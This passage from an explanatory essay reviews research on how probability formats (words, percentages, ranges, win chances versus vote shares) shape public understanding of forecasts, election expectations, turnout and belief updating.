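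People who saw the numbers may have been more cautious simply because the words gave a false impression that the plan was better than it was. The experiment used 65% for "likely", but readers in Wintle and colleagues' study took the word to mean 73–75%. It used 35% for "unlikely", which described the chance of killing civilians, and those readers took that word to mean 22–29%. Both words would therefore have made the rescue sound better than the numbers did.

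Support for a military operation is an indirect measure of certainty, though. Participants who saw numbers were slightly more confident in their own decisions, but the difference could be due to chance. These tests also did not use election win probabilities, and partisans may want more certainty about an election than a probability can give them.

Giving a numerical estimate seems to be riskier than receiving one. In a second experiment, the larger group of officials and 1,561 people online judged the chances that statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases. The researchers converted the phrases into numbers and rounded the percentages to match. Those who used percentages scored worse than those who used phrases, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the online participants.

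Officials did worse with percentages because their answers were too extreme. On average, their answers were 26 points from 50% when they gave percentages and 19 points when they used phrases. The size of the performance gap is uncertain, because it shrank to 6% and 4% when the researchers converted the phrases to numbers in a different way. The gap also came mainly from the weakest performers, and the better half of each group did about equally well in either format.

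This result is compatible with the tournament study, where exact numbers beat coarse ones, because the forecasters were different. Tournament forecasters had volunteered for repeated practice, and many had training. A phrase like "very likely" stops an unpractised person from saying 98%, and the tournament data show a small benefit of the same kind. When Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme answers to the middle of the highest or lowest category, the typical question's score improved by 0.5%. Rounding made superforecasters' extreme answers much worse, because they had good reasons for them.

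A television panel that asks its guests for percentages will therefore probably get some overconfident answers, and viewers who adopt those answers will be overconfident too. Brief training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved judgments in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

### What a single percentage leaves out

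Readers can't tell from a bare "50%" how far new information should move the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence that analysts have in reaching it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a contract on an obscure Senate race two years away may also trade at 50 cents. A rumour about the coin should hardly change the first estimate, but a rumour that the senator is ill should change the second a lot.

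It can't show disagreement either. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies judged that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI held this view with high confidence and the National Security Agency with moderate confidence. If the three had agreed on a single percentage, readers would have lost that information. (The report's key judgments gave no probability at all, so readers had to guess what "high confidence" implied about the odds.)

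A market price combines far more opinions than that, along with motives that have little to do with opinion. Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) observed Polymarket for four months and interviewed 27 people as they explored it. In *Prediction Laundering* they argue that the site removes the doubts and private interests behind each bet and shows only a clean percentage. The title adapts the philosopher John MacFarlane's idea of "knowledge laundering", in which a claim made with reservations reaches someone else as settled fact.

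Hedging is their clearest example. One participant said that in an election he would bet against his own candidate, so that a defeat would at least bring him some money. Such a bet lowers the candidate's price just as a bet from someone who expected the candidate to lose would. Another participant, experienced with cryptocurrency, used outside tools to trace large trades and sometimes found that an apparent consensus came from one person with a huge account. Anyone could in principle check the same records, but someone who sees only the percentage has no reason to.

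The interviews can't show how often any of this makes the price wrong. Other traders may correct a price that a hedge has distorted, and a large trader may know more than the rest, as the French trader seems to have in 2024. The participants described a loss of information, which is a fair complaint even when the price is accurate.

### Would a range cost trust?

One remedy is to print a range, such as "68%, give or take 10". Editors may fear that admitting uncertainty makes readers trust them less. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with 4,249 people in four online experiments and 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

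The online participants read short texts on subjects such as unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Over the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for its source.

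A range affected people's trust about equally whatever their politics, though those who disliked immigration trusted the migration figures less to begin with.

The BBC experiment ran in a live article on 15 October 2019. The article reported that unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", with the wording chosen at random for each visitor, and linked to a short survey. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, 3.56 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not change detectably. The word "estimated" had no clear effect, though journalists often rely on it. The respondents had chosen to take part, about three-quarters were men and a similar share had degrees, so less trusting readers might respond differently.

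All of this concerns facts about the present. Unemployment has a true value, and a range shows where it probably lies. A forecast of 68% already expresses uncertainty, so "58–78%" expresses uncertainty about the probability itself, and the yes-or-no outcome won't reveal which probability was right. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) distinguishes precise probabilities from approximate ones. In it, Hart, Maxim and colleagues call for more research on how to convey subjective probabilities to laypeople.

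The closest evidence on forecasts comes from *When unlikely outcomes occur*, a set of experiments on predictions that seemed to fail. Communicators kept the most credibility when they had used numbers, whether a single figure or a range.

Readers may not learn much from the range, however. In one of the online experiments, doubling its width did not make the number seem any more uncertain. Readers noticed that there was a range but apparently couldn't judge whether it was wide. A newsroom would be more candid if it printed "between 40% and 90%" instead of "68%", but some readers might treat the two much the same.

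### Do numbers make a weak source look strong?

A participant in Rohanifar and colleagues' study described the effect that critics fear: "You just see 72 percent and it feels like that is the truth". She said she knew the figure came from a mess of guesses and incentives, so a number may feel true even to people who know where it comes from. Another participant had the opposite reaction. He noticed that the percentages didn't add up and said he felt as if he were in a casino.

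Two people out of 27 show that both reactions exist, but not how common either is. The participants also spent their sessions exploring Polymarket, and the researchers say their sample does not represent people who see the odds only in the news. Nobody in the study saw the same forecast in words, so the study can't show how much of the authority came from the number.

Experiments that compare words with numbers have had mixed results. In Collins and Mandel (2019), *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, forecasters who gave a low probability to something that then happened seemed more credible if they had used a number. When the event didn't happen, those who had used words seemed more credible. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. If numbers generally made forecasters seem more authoritative, they should have helped in every case.

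These experiments don't test the complaint that numbers add more credibility to weak sources than to good ones. A direct test would attribute the same forecast to a well-tested election model, a prediction market with few traders or an anonymous blogger, and give it as "68%" to some readers and as "likely" to others. If the complaint is right, readers' trust in the three sources should differ less when they see the percentage.

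Until someone runs that test, the evidence that numbers lend forecasts undeserved authority is mostly anecdotal. Researchers who have tested whether numbers make readers too certain have found little support for the idea, though people who have to come up with a number themselves do tend to overstate their certainty. The strongest objection is that a number hides disagreement and the method behind the forecast, but this applies at least as much to "likely" as to "68%". If a word replaced the number, readers still wouldn't know who made the forecast or how, and they would be less sure what the forecast was.

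## What do election forecasts do to voters' expectations?

Election forecasts can report a candidate's expected share of the vote or her chance of winning, and the same percentage means very different things in each case. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote is heading for a comfortable win, while one with a 55% chance of winning is in a nearly even race. Decades of polls have accustomed readers to vote shares. When researchers have shown people one number or the other and asked what they expect, win probabilities have tended to give people a better idea of who will win but a worse idea of how many votes the winner will get.

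### How a vote share becomes a chance of winning

A forecaster starts with an expected vote share and an estimate of how wrong it might be. If the errors follow the normal curve, the familiar bell shape, a candidate's chance in a two-way race is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m - 50}{s}\right)$$

Here m is the expected vote share in percent, s is its standard error (the typical size of a miss), and Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard errors above its centre. Suppose m is 52 and s is 2. The candidate loses if the result falls below 50%, which is one standard error below the forecast. That happens about 16% of the time, so the chance of winning is about 84%.

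A pollster would describe the same evidence as 52% with a margin of error of 4 points, or about two standard errors. A newspaper might then call the race a statistical tie. "Statistical tie" and "84% chance" are both fair descriptions of the same lead, though they sound contradictory.

| Expected vote share | Chance if s = 1 | Chance if s = 2 | Chance if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.4% | 66% | 58% | 54% |
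| 51% | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 52% | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

Forecasters who predict the same vote share can disagree a lot about the chance of winning. A candidate predicted to get 52% of the vote could be given a 98% or a 69% chance of winning, depending on how much the forecaster trusts the polls.

In a close race, a candidate's chance of winning is also very sensitive to small changes in the vote. Late in an American presidential campaign, a reasonable standard error for the forecast vote share is about 1.6 points. With that error, a candidate whose expected share rises from 50% to 50.4% goes from a 50% chance of winning to a 60% chance. A ten-point jump in a candidate's chances may therefore reflect a change of only four voters in every thousand. A single poll of 1,000 people could not detect that change, because it has a standard error of about 1.6 points from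 sampling alone. The same change hardly matters in a lopsided race. The statistician Andrew Gelman and three colleagues explain in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020) that a given uncertainty about the vote leaves the winner much more uncertain at 50/50 than at 55/45.

Presidential forecasts are more complicated because the Electoral College, not the national vote, decides the winner. If a candidate needs 51.6% of the national vote to have an even chance in the decisive states, 51.6 replaces 50 in the formula.

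A forecast that gives each candidate an even chance of winning can still allow for a decisive result. In 2024, forecasts put the race near 50/50, and Donald Trump won every swing state with a national margin of under two points. Some critics thought the forecasters should have seen the sweep coming. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, replies that all the serious forecasters had presented more than 300 electoral votes as a real possibility for either candidate. Polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states, so close states often go to the same candidate.

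Silver tried to explain this to his readers during that campaign. In a newsletter post called *55/45 is a really close race*, he argued that polls were not accurate enough to justify much more confidence than that.

### What readers make of an 87% chance

In the best-known experiment on the subject, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020, *Projecting Confidence*) asked 4,151 members of a national American survey panel to imagine a Senate race between candidate A, who shared most of the participant's views and was well qualified, and candidate B, who did not share those views and was less qualified. Participants then read a forecast that supposedly came from "a prominent group of statisticians".

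Each person was randomly assigned to see one of three kinds of forecast. Some saw Candidate A's expected share of the vote, which ranged from 45% to 55%, some saw the corresponding chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and others saw both. According to Pew Research Center, which runs the panel, one version read "Candidate A has an 87% chance of victory". Everyone then rated how certain they were about who would win, and estimated A's vote share and chance of winning.

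| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of victory" | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| What the forecast implied | 55% | 87% |

Westwood and colleagues conclude that probabilities make an election look more decided than it is. A 64.6% vote share would be a landslide. Across all the forecasts, people who saw a probability also felt more certain about who would win, by 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The effect was stronger when candidate A was ahead.

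Silver objected on Twitter that people who saw an 87% chance and answered 70% were underconfident, which contradicted the paper's argument. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but he was right about the chance of winning. Both groups put A's chance too low, by 17 points among those who saw the probability and by 27 among those who saw the vote share. The penalty for a wrong belief, measured as before, is 0.029 for the first group's average answer and 0.075 for the second's.

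Both readings are correct descriptions, because they concern different beliefs. The participants who saw a probability knew more about who would win and less about the votes. Which group was better informed depends on how people use the information. Someone deciding whether to bet on A needs to know A's chance of winning, while someone deciding whether a campaign still needs volunteers may care more about how close the race is.

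Participants may have instead estimated the share A would get if A won, but that can't explain much, because A's average share in the cases where A wins is only about 56%, given the spread behind the 87% figure.

A better explanation is that many people confuse vote share with the chance of winning. About 38% gave the same number for A's vote share and A's chance of winning. Nearly half of those people answered 50 to both, which may have meant "I don't know", but that still leaves about a fifth of all participants who gave one number for both quantities. The average answers also fit this explanation. A person who expected A to get 64.6% of the vote but gave A only a 69.9% chance of winning would have to think that the vote forecast had a standard error of about 28 points. The averages for people who saw the vote share imply about 27 points. Both figures are far larger than the error of any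 real forecast.

Outright copying was less common. Among people who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within a point of it, as if an 87% chance meant 87% of the vote. At the 87% forecast, this would raise the group's average by less than three points, about a third of the gap between 56.5% and 64.6%. Most of the rest must come from people who knew that 87% was not a vote share but converted it badly. Only 2.1% of the people who saw both numbers made the copying mistake, but their estimates of A's chance of winning were further from the forecast than those of people who saw the probability alone.

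The 69.9% is also an average, so it may combine people who accepted the 87% forecast with people who stayed near 50%. In that case, few participants deliberately lowered the forecast to 70%.

The two kinds of forecast were not quite equivalent. Half of the people who saw only a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken literally, a 55% share with that margin makes victory practically certain, because 50% is about five standard errors away, whereas an 87% chance of winning implies a standard error of about 4.4 points. According to the paper's formulas, the margin describes the uncertainty in the average of a set of simulated polls, while the probability uses the wider spread of the individual polls. The inconsistency probably mattered little, because people who saw the margin gave much the same answers as those who didn't. That is discouraging for newsrooms, which usually rely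 on the margin of error to tell readers that a lead may not be real.

### The mistake runs in both directions

Participants in the Senate experiment may have had good reason to doubt the forecast. Many had seen confident forecasts fail in 2016, so answering 70% after reading 87% could be sensible caution. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018) avoided this problem in *High Chances and Close Margins* by asking people what the forecaster had predicted instead of what they believed themselves.

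In a study run in five waves between August and November 2016, 1,244 Americans answered questions online about the real forecasts on FiveThirtyEight. Some saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning, which averaged about 75%, and guessed the site's forecast of her vote share. Their average guess was 60.6%, while the site's figure was 52.5%. Others saw the vote share and guessed her chance of winning. Their average guess was 59.3%, while the site's figure was 74.1%. In all five waves, people overestimated her vote share and underestimated her chance of winning.

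Vote shares therefore mislead readers too. If a newspaper drops win probabilities because readers exaggerate them, many readers will think that a fairly strong favourite is barely ahead.

FiveThirtyEight's conversion might have been wrong, so the guesses could have been better than they looked. To rule this out, the researchers built a problem with a known answer. A jar holds 99 marbles, some red and some green, and every possible number of red marbles is equally likely. A statistician sees 20 marbles drawn, each put back before the next draw. If 13 of the 20 are red, the statistician expects 63 red marbles in the jar, a lead of 27 over green, and gives a 91% chance that most are red. The rules determine the uncertainty exactly, so there is only one correct way to convert the lead into the chance. The 197 participants saw either the lead or the chance and guessed the other, and could earn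 up to a dollar for accuracy. In every version of the problem, they made the same mistakes as before, both when guessing the chance from the lead and when guessing the lead from the chance.

The format also changed how people bet. In one study, 418 people could stake up to $5 on an upcoming basketball game, and each dollar on the winning team paid $3. When one team was a strong favourite, with a 91% chance of winning and a predicted lead of 14 points, people who saw the probability bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on the underdog, compared with $1.62 more for people who saw the predicted lead. In a close game, the format made no significant difference. Each dollar bet on the strong favourite had an expected return of $2.73, so the people who saw the probability made the more profitable bets. The researchers say probabilities make forecasts look more extreme, but in this case the more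 extreme impression was more accurate.

Shen and Urminsky (2019) report the same mismatch in their longer paper, *High Chances and Close Margins*, across five studies and nine replications with nearly 5,000 people in total, making it one of the few findings in this field to be repeated so many times.

### A real forecast of a real election

Most of these experiments studied Americans and two-sided contests. In countries with many parties, the party with the most votes may not form the government, and the interesting events include whether a party enters parliament at all. *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* (Bauer, Klima and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers in Germany, therefore recommends that poll reports give the probabilities of events instead of party shares, partly because journalists write about the shares as if they were certain. The American studies might suggest the opposite.

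Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, tested both kinds of forecast in the 2022 French presidential election. The race had multiple candidates, and the top two in the first round would go through to a runoff. The researchers registered their research questions before they received the data. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,934 French people from 1 to 8 April, just before the vote.

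The researchers presented forecasts from *The Economist*'s model in three ways: each candidate's expected vote share, each candidate's probability of reaching the runoff, and a verbal version that called Emmanuel Macron "extremely likely" and Marine Le Pen "very likely" to reach it. They randomly assigned participants to see none, one, two or all three of these, which made eight groups of roughly 370 people. Participants then estimated the vote shares of Macron, Le Pen and one other candidate, gave the lowest and highest share each might get, and named the two candidates they expected in the runoff.

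People who saw no forecast overestimated the vote shares. On average, they expected Macron to get about 40%, and he got about 28%. They expected Valérie Pécresse to get about 20%, and she got 5%. Compared with seeing no forecast, seeing only the forecast vote shares lowered the estimate for Macron by 4.7 points. Seeing only the probabilities raised it by 4.1 points, moving it further from the result. When participants saw both, these effects cancelled out.

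The vote-share forecast also changed people's estimates less than one might expect. It lowered the average estimate of Macron's vote share from about 40% to about 35%, less than half of the way to his actual share, even though it gave people the same kind of number they were asked to estimate.

Probabilities also made people less sure about vote shares. Participants who saw them gave a wider range of plausible shares for Macron, Le Pen and Pécresse. This is compatible with the American result, where probabilities made people more certain about who would win, because a person can become surer that Macron will reach the runoff while becoming less sure of his vote share.

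Averaged over all the combinations of formats, seeing win probabilities made people more likely to name the right two finalists, which is what those probabilities are supposed to help with. Seeing vote shares helped by about the same amount. Neither format improved the answers significantly on its own, but people who saw both did significantly better than people who saw nothing, whether or not they also saw the verbal version. The verbal version made little difference to most answers.

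Adding a vote share made people's estimates of the chance of winning worse in the American Senate study, but it helped people pick the finalists in the French study. Picking two names is easier than estimating a chance, and a chart of vote shares shows the candidates' order at a glance. Barnfield and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to a news page, because the election was real and the participants were thinking about it anyway.

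The French forecast underestimated Jean-Luc Mélenchon. It gave him about 15% shortly before the survey, and he got about 22%, close behind Le Pen. The researchers measured accuracy against both the forecast and the result and found a similar pattern.

### Can a forecast keep people at home?

If readers overestimate a favourite's lead, some might not bother to vote. Political scientists usually start from a simple condition, which the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out in 1968. A person votes if

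$$P \times B + D > C$$

where P is the chance of casting the decisive vote, B is how much the person gains if the better candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty and C is the cost in time and trouble. P is tiny in a large election, but B can be enormous for someone who counts the benefits to the whole country, so the product need not be negligible.

A forecast should affect P much less than it appears to. If the uncertainty stays the same, the chance of a tie is proportional to the height of the bell curve at the 50% mark. P is therefore 87% of its toss-up value when the favourite has a 70% chance of winning, 61% when the chance is 84% and 7% when it is 99%. A voter who understood a 70% forecast would have almost as much reason to vote as in an even race. But a voter who took it to mean that the favourite would get 60% of the vote, with an error of a couple of points, would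 think a tie was practically impossible. Confusing the chance of winning with the share of the vote could thus keep people at home even when the forecast gives them little reason to stay there.

Westwood and colleagues used a game to test how forecasts affect behaviour. In each of five rounds, 1,171 people joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. They won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw an expected vote share and a probability of winning, which the researchers had picked at random.

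People voted less often as the probability of winning moved away from 50%. Compared with an even chance, a 70% chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90% chance lowered it by 6.9. The effect did not depend on people's skill with numbers, and the researchers detected no difference between favourites and underdogs. They found no significant effect of the vote share.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect per point was similar for the probability (0.17) and the vote share (0.13), but vote shares only ranged from 40% to 60%, so their estimate is very imprecise. The format may matter mainly because a small lead in vote share becomes a large number when expressed as a probability. If people react about equally to each point above 50, a forecast of 52% of the vote would discourage hardly anyone, while an "84% chance" for the same candidate would discourage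 many more.

The game also differs from an election in ways that make the size of the effect doubtful. Voting cost $1 and winning paid $4 more than losing, so a vote was worth the money only if it had at least a one-in-four chance of deciding the round. Most players would have earned more by never voting, so those who stayed out after seeing lopsided odds were often making the better financial choice. Civic duty, which may be the main reason many people vote, plays little part in a game between Team A and Team B.

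Asking people whether they intend to vote doesn't settle the question. Urminsky and colleagues found no significant effect of the forecast's format on intentions, but their study had only 226 participants. In the Senate experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote, whatever they had seen, but saying so takes no effort.

Field experiments have the large advantage of using real elections and official voting records. In *Pivotality and Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2014) studied the rerun of a tied race for the Massachusetts legislature. They reminded randomly selected voters of the tie and told them the new election would be close. This had little effect on turnout, even though a tie in one's own district is probably the best evidence a voter could get that a vote might matter.

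Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, sent people poll results that made an election for governor look close or not close. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not their turnout. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between how close people thought the race was and whether they voted. The researchers caution that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

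Some researchers dispute these null results. Westwood and colleagues point out that the experiments relied on postcards, which people may never have read, and that poll results delivered by telephone did raise turnout among those who answered. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (2024), Biggers, Hendry and Huber argue that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a message about something else, so the wording might have affected turnout as well as the closeness. Hall, in Free Systems, cites a study of Swiss referendums in which well-publicised close polls raised turnout by a few points, but he thinks such effects are usually small.

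Turnout seems to fall much more when the result is almost certain. France's overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out, and a study of the reform that ended this estimated that it had lowered turnout by about 12 percentage points. An exit poll is far more conclusive than a forecast, but a forecast of 99% might feel similar to a reader. If so, overconfident forecasts would be the most likely to keep people at home, and a forecast of 60% or 70% might have little effect.

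The field experiments varied messages and polls about how close a race was, but none showed voters a win probability. The evidence that win probabilities lower turnout comes from the game. A proper test would be to show forecasts of a real race to a random half of a large group of voters, then check public records to see who voted.

### What the forecasts did in 2016

Before the 2016 presidential election, published forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. FiveThirtyEight's forecast was among the lowest, and critics attacked it as too cautious. *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), another post on Gelman's blog, describes one critique from the eve of the election that soon looked embarrassing. The critic had not allowed for the possibility that the polls were wrong.

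Most of this disagreement was probably about the size of the polls' errors rather than Clinton's lead. An expected vote share of 52.5% gives about a 75% chance of winning if the standard error is 3.7 points and a 99% chance if it is 1.1 points (ignoring the Electoral College). Westwood and colleagues blame the forecasts above 90% on modellers who did not allow for errors that many polls shared. They cite research showing that election polls' true error is often about twice the reported sampling error.

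The forecasts had a large audience, especially on the left. Between August and Election Day, cable news channels mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day, and channels with liberal viewers mentioned them more often. Twitter users posted links to the main forecasts 281,661 times, about ten times as often as links to the main collections of polls. Every site in the study that published a win probability had a mostly left-leaning audience.

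Clinton's supporters were also unusually confident. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, more than 30% of Democrats expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit", the highest share for any party in the close elections since 2000. From 1952 to 2016, people who gave this answer were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race, even after adjusting for whether they had voted before. But Clinton led in the polls, and Democrats may have heard more good news about her from every source, so the survey can't show that forecasts caused the confidence.

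Even on generous assumptions, the forecasts' effect on Democratic turnout looks too small to have changed the result. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and would have won the presidency with all three. If forecasts alone produced the confidence of that 30% of Democrats, and that confidence caused the whole 2.5% drop in their turnout, about 0.75% of Democrats would have stayed home because of the forecasts. Clinton had about 47% of the vote in these states, so she would have lost roughly 0.35 points in each. That is enough to flip Michigan, but only about half of what she needed in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

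The game suggests a larger effect. If a third of Clinton's supporters followed the forecasts and reacted as the players did, with turnout falling by 3.4 to 6.9 points, she would have lost about 0.5 to 1.1 points. The top of that range would have changed the result. But the field experiments suggest that real voters react less than the players did, and both calculations assume that no Trump supporter stayed home because his chances looked hopeless. Forecasts could therefore have decided the 2016 election, but the evidence makes that unlikely. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them*, a summary of Shen and Urminsky's work, likewise says that the misreading is unlikely to change major voting decisions, though it might affect how much time and money people give to political activism.

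Officials may have reacted to Clinton's apparent lead more than voters did. According to press reports that Westwood and colleagues cite, the Obama administration's response to Russian interference was muted partly because it was confident she would win. James Comey, then the FBI director, wrote to Congress shortly before the election about reopening the investigation into her emails, and later said he had been certain she would win. The administration and Comey could both have got that impression from the polls alone.

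People kept acting on election forecasts after the failure of 2016. On the night of the 2018 midterms, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. PredictIt's price for a Republican win rose above 50 cents, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points before falling back. Financial experts doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because little else was happening in the United States and the only open bond market was in London, where it was one in the morning. But traders watching the same early counts could have made the same mistake without the model.

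## Do readers adopt a published forecast, and does the effect last?

The experiments on election forecasts measured people's beliefs within minutes of showing them a forecast. A newspaper's readers may see a forecast and then read other things for weeks before learning the result. The forecast can improve their beliefs in the meantime only if they shift their beliefs towards it and then remember it or see it again.

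### The experiment nobody has published

The natural test would show live odds beside ordinary news stories to a random half of a few thousand readers for several months. All the readers would give their own probabilities, and the researchers would compare the two halves' Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Nobody appears to have published such a test, whether with market prices, expert forecasts or AI forecasts.

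Finding enough events for a study is harder than finding enough readers. Suppose an event has a 68% chance, half of the readers would answer 50%, and the other half adopt the printed 68%. If the event happens, the adopters' score is better by 0.148. If it doesn't, their score is worse by 0.212. On average they come out ahead by 0.032, but the result on any single event varies by far more than that, and adding readers doesn't help because they all share the same outcome. It takes about 110 independent events like this one for the adopters' advantage to reach two standard errors. A network that runs a ticker all year could supply that many, but a single election night has too few.

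Researchers have come closer to answering this question by studying people who make forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) compares people who forecast real events under several conditions, in some of which they saw data charts or a model's predictions. Some questions were much easier than others, so the researchers put the Brier scores for each question on a common scale before combining them. Accuracy improved most when charts were available and skilled forecasters saw the model's predictions. Offering more models or interactive features did not improve accuracy.

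In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), researchers randomly assigned people to forecast with or without a chatbot's help. They told one version of the chatbot to reason like a superforecaster, starting from how often similar events had happened before, while another version gave noisier advice. Both chatbot groups forecast more accurately than the control group, and the researchers detected no difference between the two versions. But the study had only six questions, so a chatbot that happened to lean the right way on two or three of them could have produced much of the gain.

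Both studies make it plausible that a forecast can improve the beliefs of someone trying to get the answer right. Unlike news readers, though, the participants had agreed to make forecasts and had the help in front of them when they answered.

The best evidence on how the general public responds to published forecasts comes from economics, where experiments have measured how far people move their own estimates towards a real forecast. If the source's accuracy is known, the effect on readers' accuracy can be calculated from that shift. These experiments can't show how many people would notice a forecast in the corner of a screen, because the researchers showed it to every participant.

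### How far people move

The clearest measurement comes from Roth and Wohlfart's *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (2019). In the summer of 2017, they asked 1,124 Americans with full-time jobs how likely the economy was to shrink in the last quarter of that year. They then showed each person one real forecast from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters, with a chart comparing it to the person's own answer. People were randomly assigned to see either the panel's most pessimistic forecast, a 35% chance, or one of its most optimistic, 5%.

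The participants' median estimate was initially 40%, much gloomier than the professional panel's 15%. After seeing a forecast, participants moved their estimates about a third of the way toward it, on average. The two groups had read forecasts 30 points apart, so they ended up about 10 points apart. Both forecasts were real and current, and an editor could honestly have quoted either.

A reader's expected penalty for a wrong belief, measured as in earlier sections, depends on how far the reader moves:

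$$\text{penalty} = \big[(1-w)(b-p) + w(f-p)\big]^2$$

Here b is the reader's belief before seeing the forecast, f is the forecast, p is the real chance and w is the share of the gap between b and f that the reader closes. If the forecast is exactly right, the second term is zero, and closing a third of the gap cuts the penalty to (2/3)², or 44%, of its original size.

The table applies the formula to a reader who starts at 40%, with the median professional's 15% standing in for the real chance. The first and third forecasts come from the experiment, and the second is hypothetical.

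| Forecast shown | Reader's new belief | Penalty (0.063 with no forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.018 |
| 15% | 32% | 0.028 |
| 35% | 38% | 0.054 |

The 5% forecast was too optimistic, but it would have left this reader closer to 15% than a correct forecast would have. This doesn't justify a newsroom exaggerating, because anyone who fully adopted the 5% would have ended up too low, and readers who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to ignore the next forecast.

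Responses also varied widely around the average. Of the people who saw the 5% forecast, 11.5% didn't change their estimate, and 68.6% moved part or all of the way towards it. The rest overshot or moved away. Among those who saw 35%, nearly a third overshot or moved away. Roth and Wohlfart suspect that some of these odd movements come from typing errors, and some from people reconsidering their estimates because the survey made them think harder about the economy.

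Roth and Wohlfart asked for the revised estimate at the end of the survey, about ten minutes after the forecast, which made people less likely to simply repeat the number they had read. The forecast also changed answers to other questions. People who became more pessimistic about the economy thought they were more likely to lose their jobs, and they planned to increase their spending by less. Someone who was only repeating the 35% figure would have had no reason to change their spending plans.

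People who don't usually follow economic news and people who were less sure of their first answer changed their answers most. Among people without a degree, though, confidence made no difference. The readers a published forecast could influence most may therefore be the least likely to see it.

### A forecast against a news story

*Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) compared the effects of plain figures and journalism. It surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018, whose inflation forecasts tended to be too high. A control group received no information, and everyone else received one randomly chosen item. The table shows how much some items lowered expected inflation relative to the control group.

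| What people read | Change at once | Change after three months |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's inflation forecast, 1.9% | −1.1 points | −0.2 |
| The Federal Reserve's inflation target, 2% | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| The official statement from its rate-setting committee | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| A *USA Today* report on the same committee meeting | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| The rate of population growth, 2% | −0.2 | −0.1 |

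The last item has almost nothing to do with inflation. The researchers included it to measure anchoring, a drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. Anchoring might account for about a fifth of the forecast's immediate effect and as much as half of the newspaper report's.

The researchers think people discounted the article because it came from a newspaper. In their surveys, people rated newspapers as less credible than friends, colleagues and social media. People with low incomes and little education discounted the article most, but they reacted to the official statement as others did.

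But some readers may also have responded to how the articles described inflation. The report that participants read in June began with inflation "creeping higher", which gave them little reason to lower their forecasts. It reduced their expectations by about 0.3 points. The report that participants read in May called inflation "modest" and reduced expectations by about 0.6 points, though the difference could be due to chance.

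Under either explanation, people responded more to a bare figure than to a story about the same subject. A probability printed beside a story may therefore influence readers who would learn little from the story alone. The comparison is imperfect because the official forecast came from the institution that sets interest rates, while a newspaper's probability usually comes from a market or a model that readers know less about.

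### How fast the effect fades

Two weeks after the recession experiment, Roth and Wohlfart interviewed 737 of the participants again without showing them anything new. About 40% of the original effect remained, so people who had at first closed a third of the gap had closed about 13% of it two weeks later. By the formula above, an exactly right forecast would have reduced the penalty by 56% at first and by 25% after two weeks.

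The inflation forecast lost about three-quarters of its effect within three months, and both its effect and the newspaper report's were gone within six. The researchers' estimates imply that only about 30% of the newspaper report's effect was left after three months, an amount barely distinguishable from zero, although they describe this effect as longer lived and say half of it was left.

The effect of a forecast should sometimes fade. A recession forecast should count for less once newer economic data have come out, and holding on to it for six months would be a mistake. But people also forgot information that was still correct. Researchers told participants about the Federal Reserve's 2% target, which they remembered little of after three months and almost nothing of after six.

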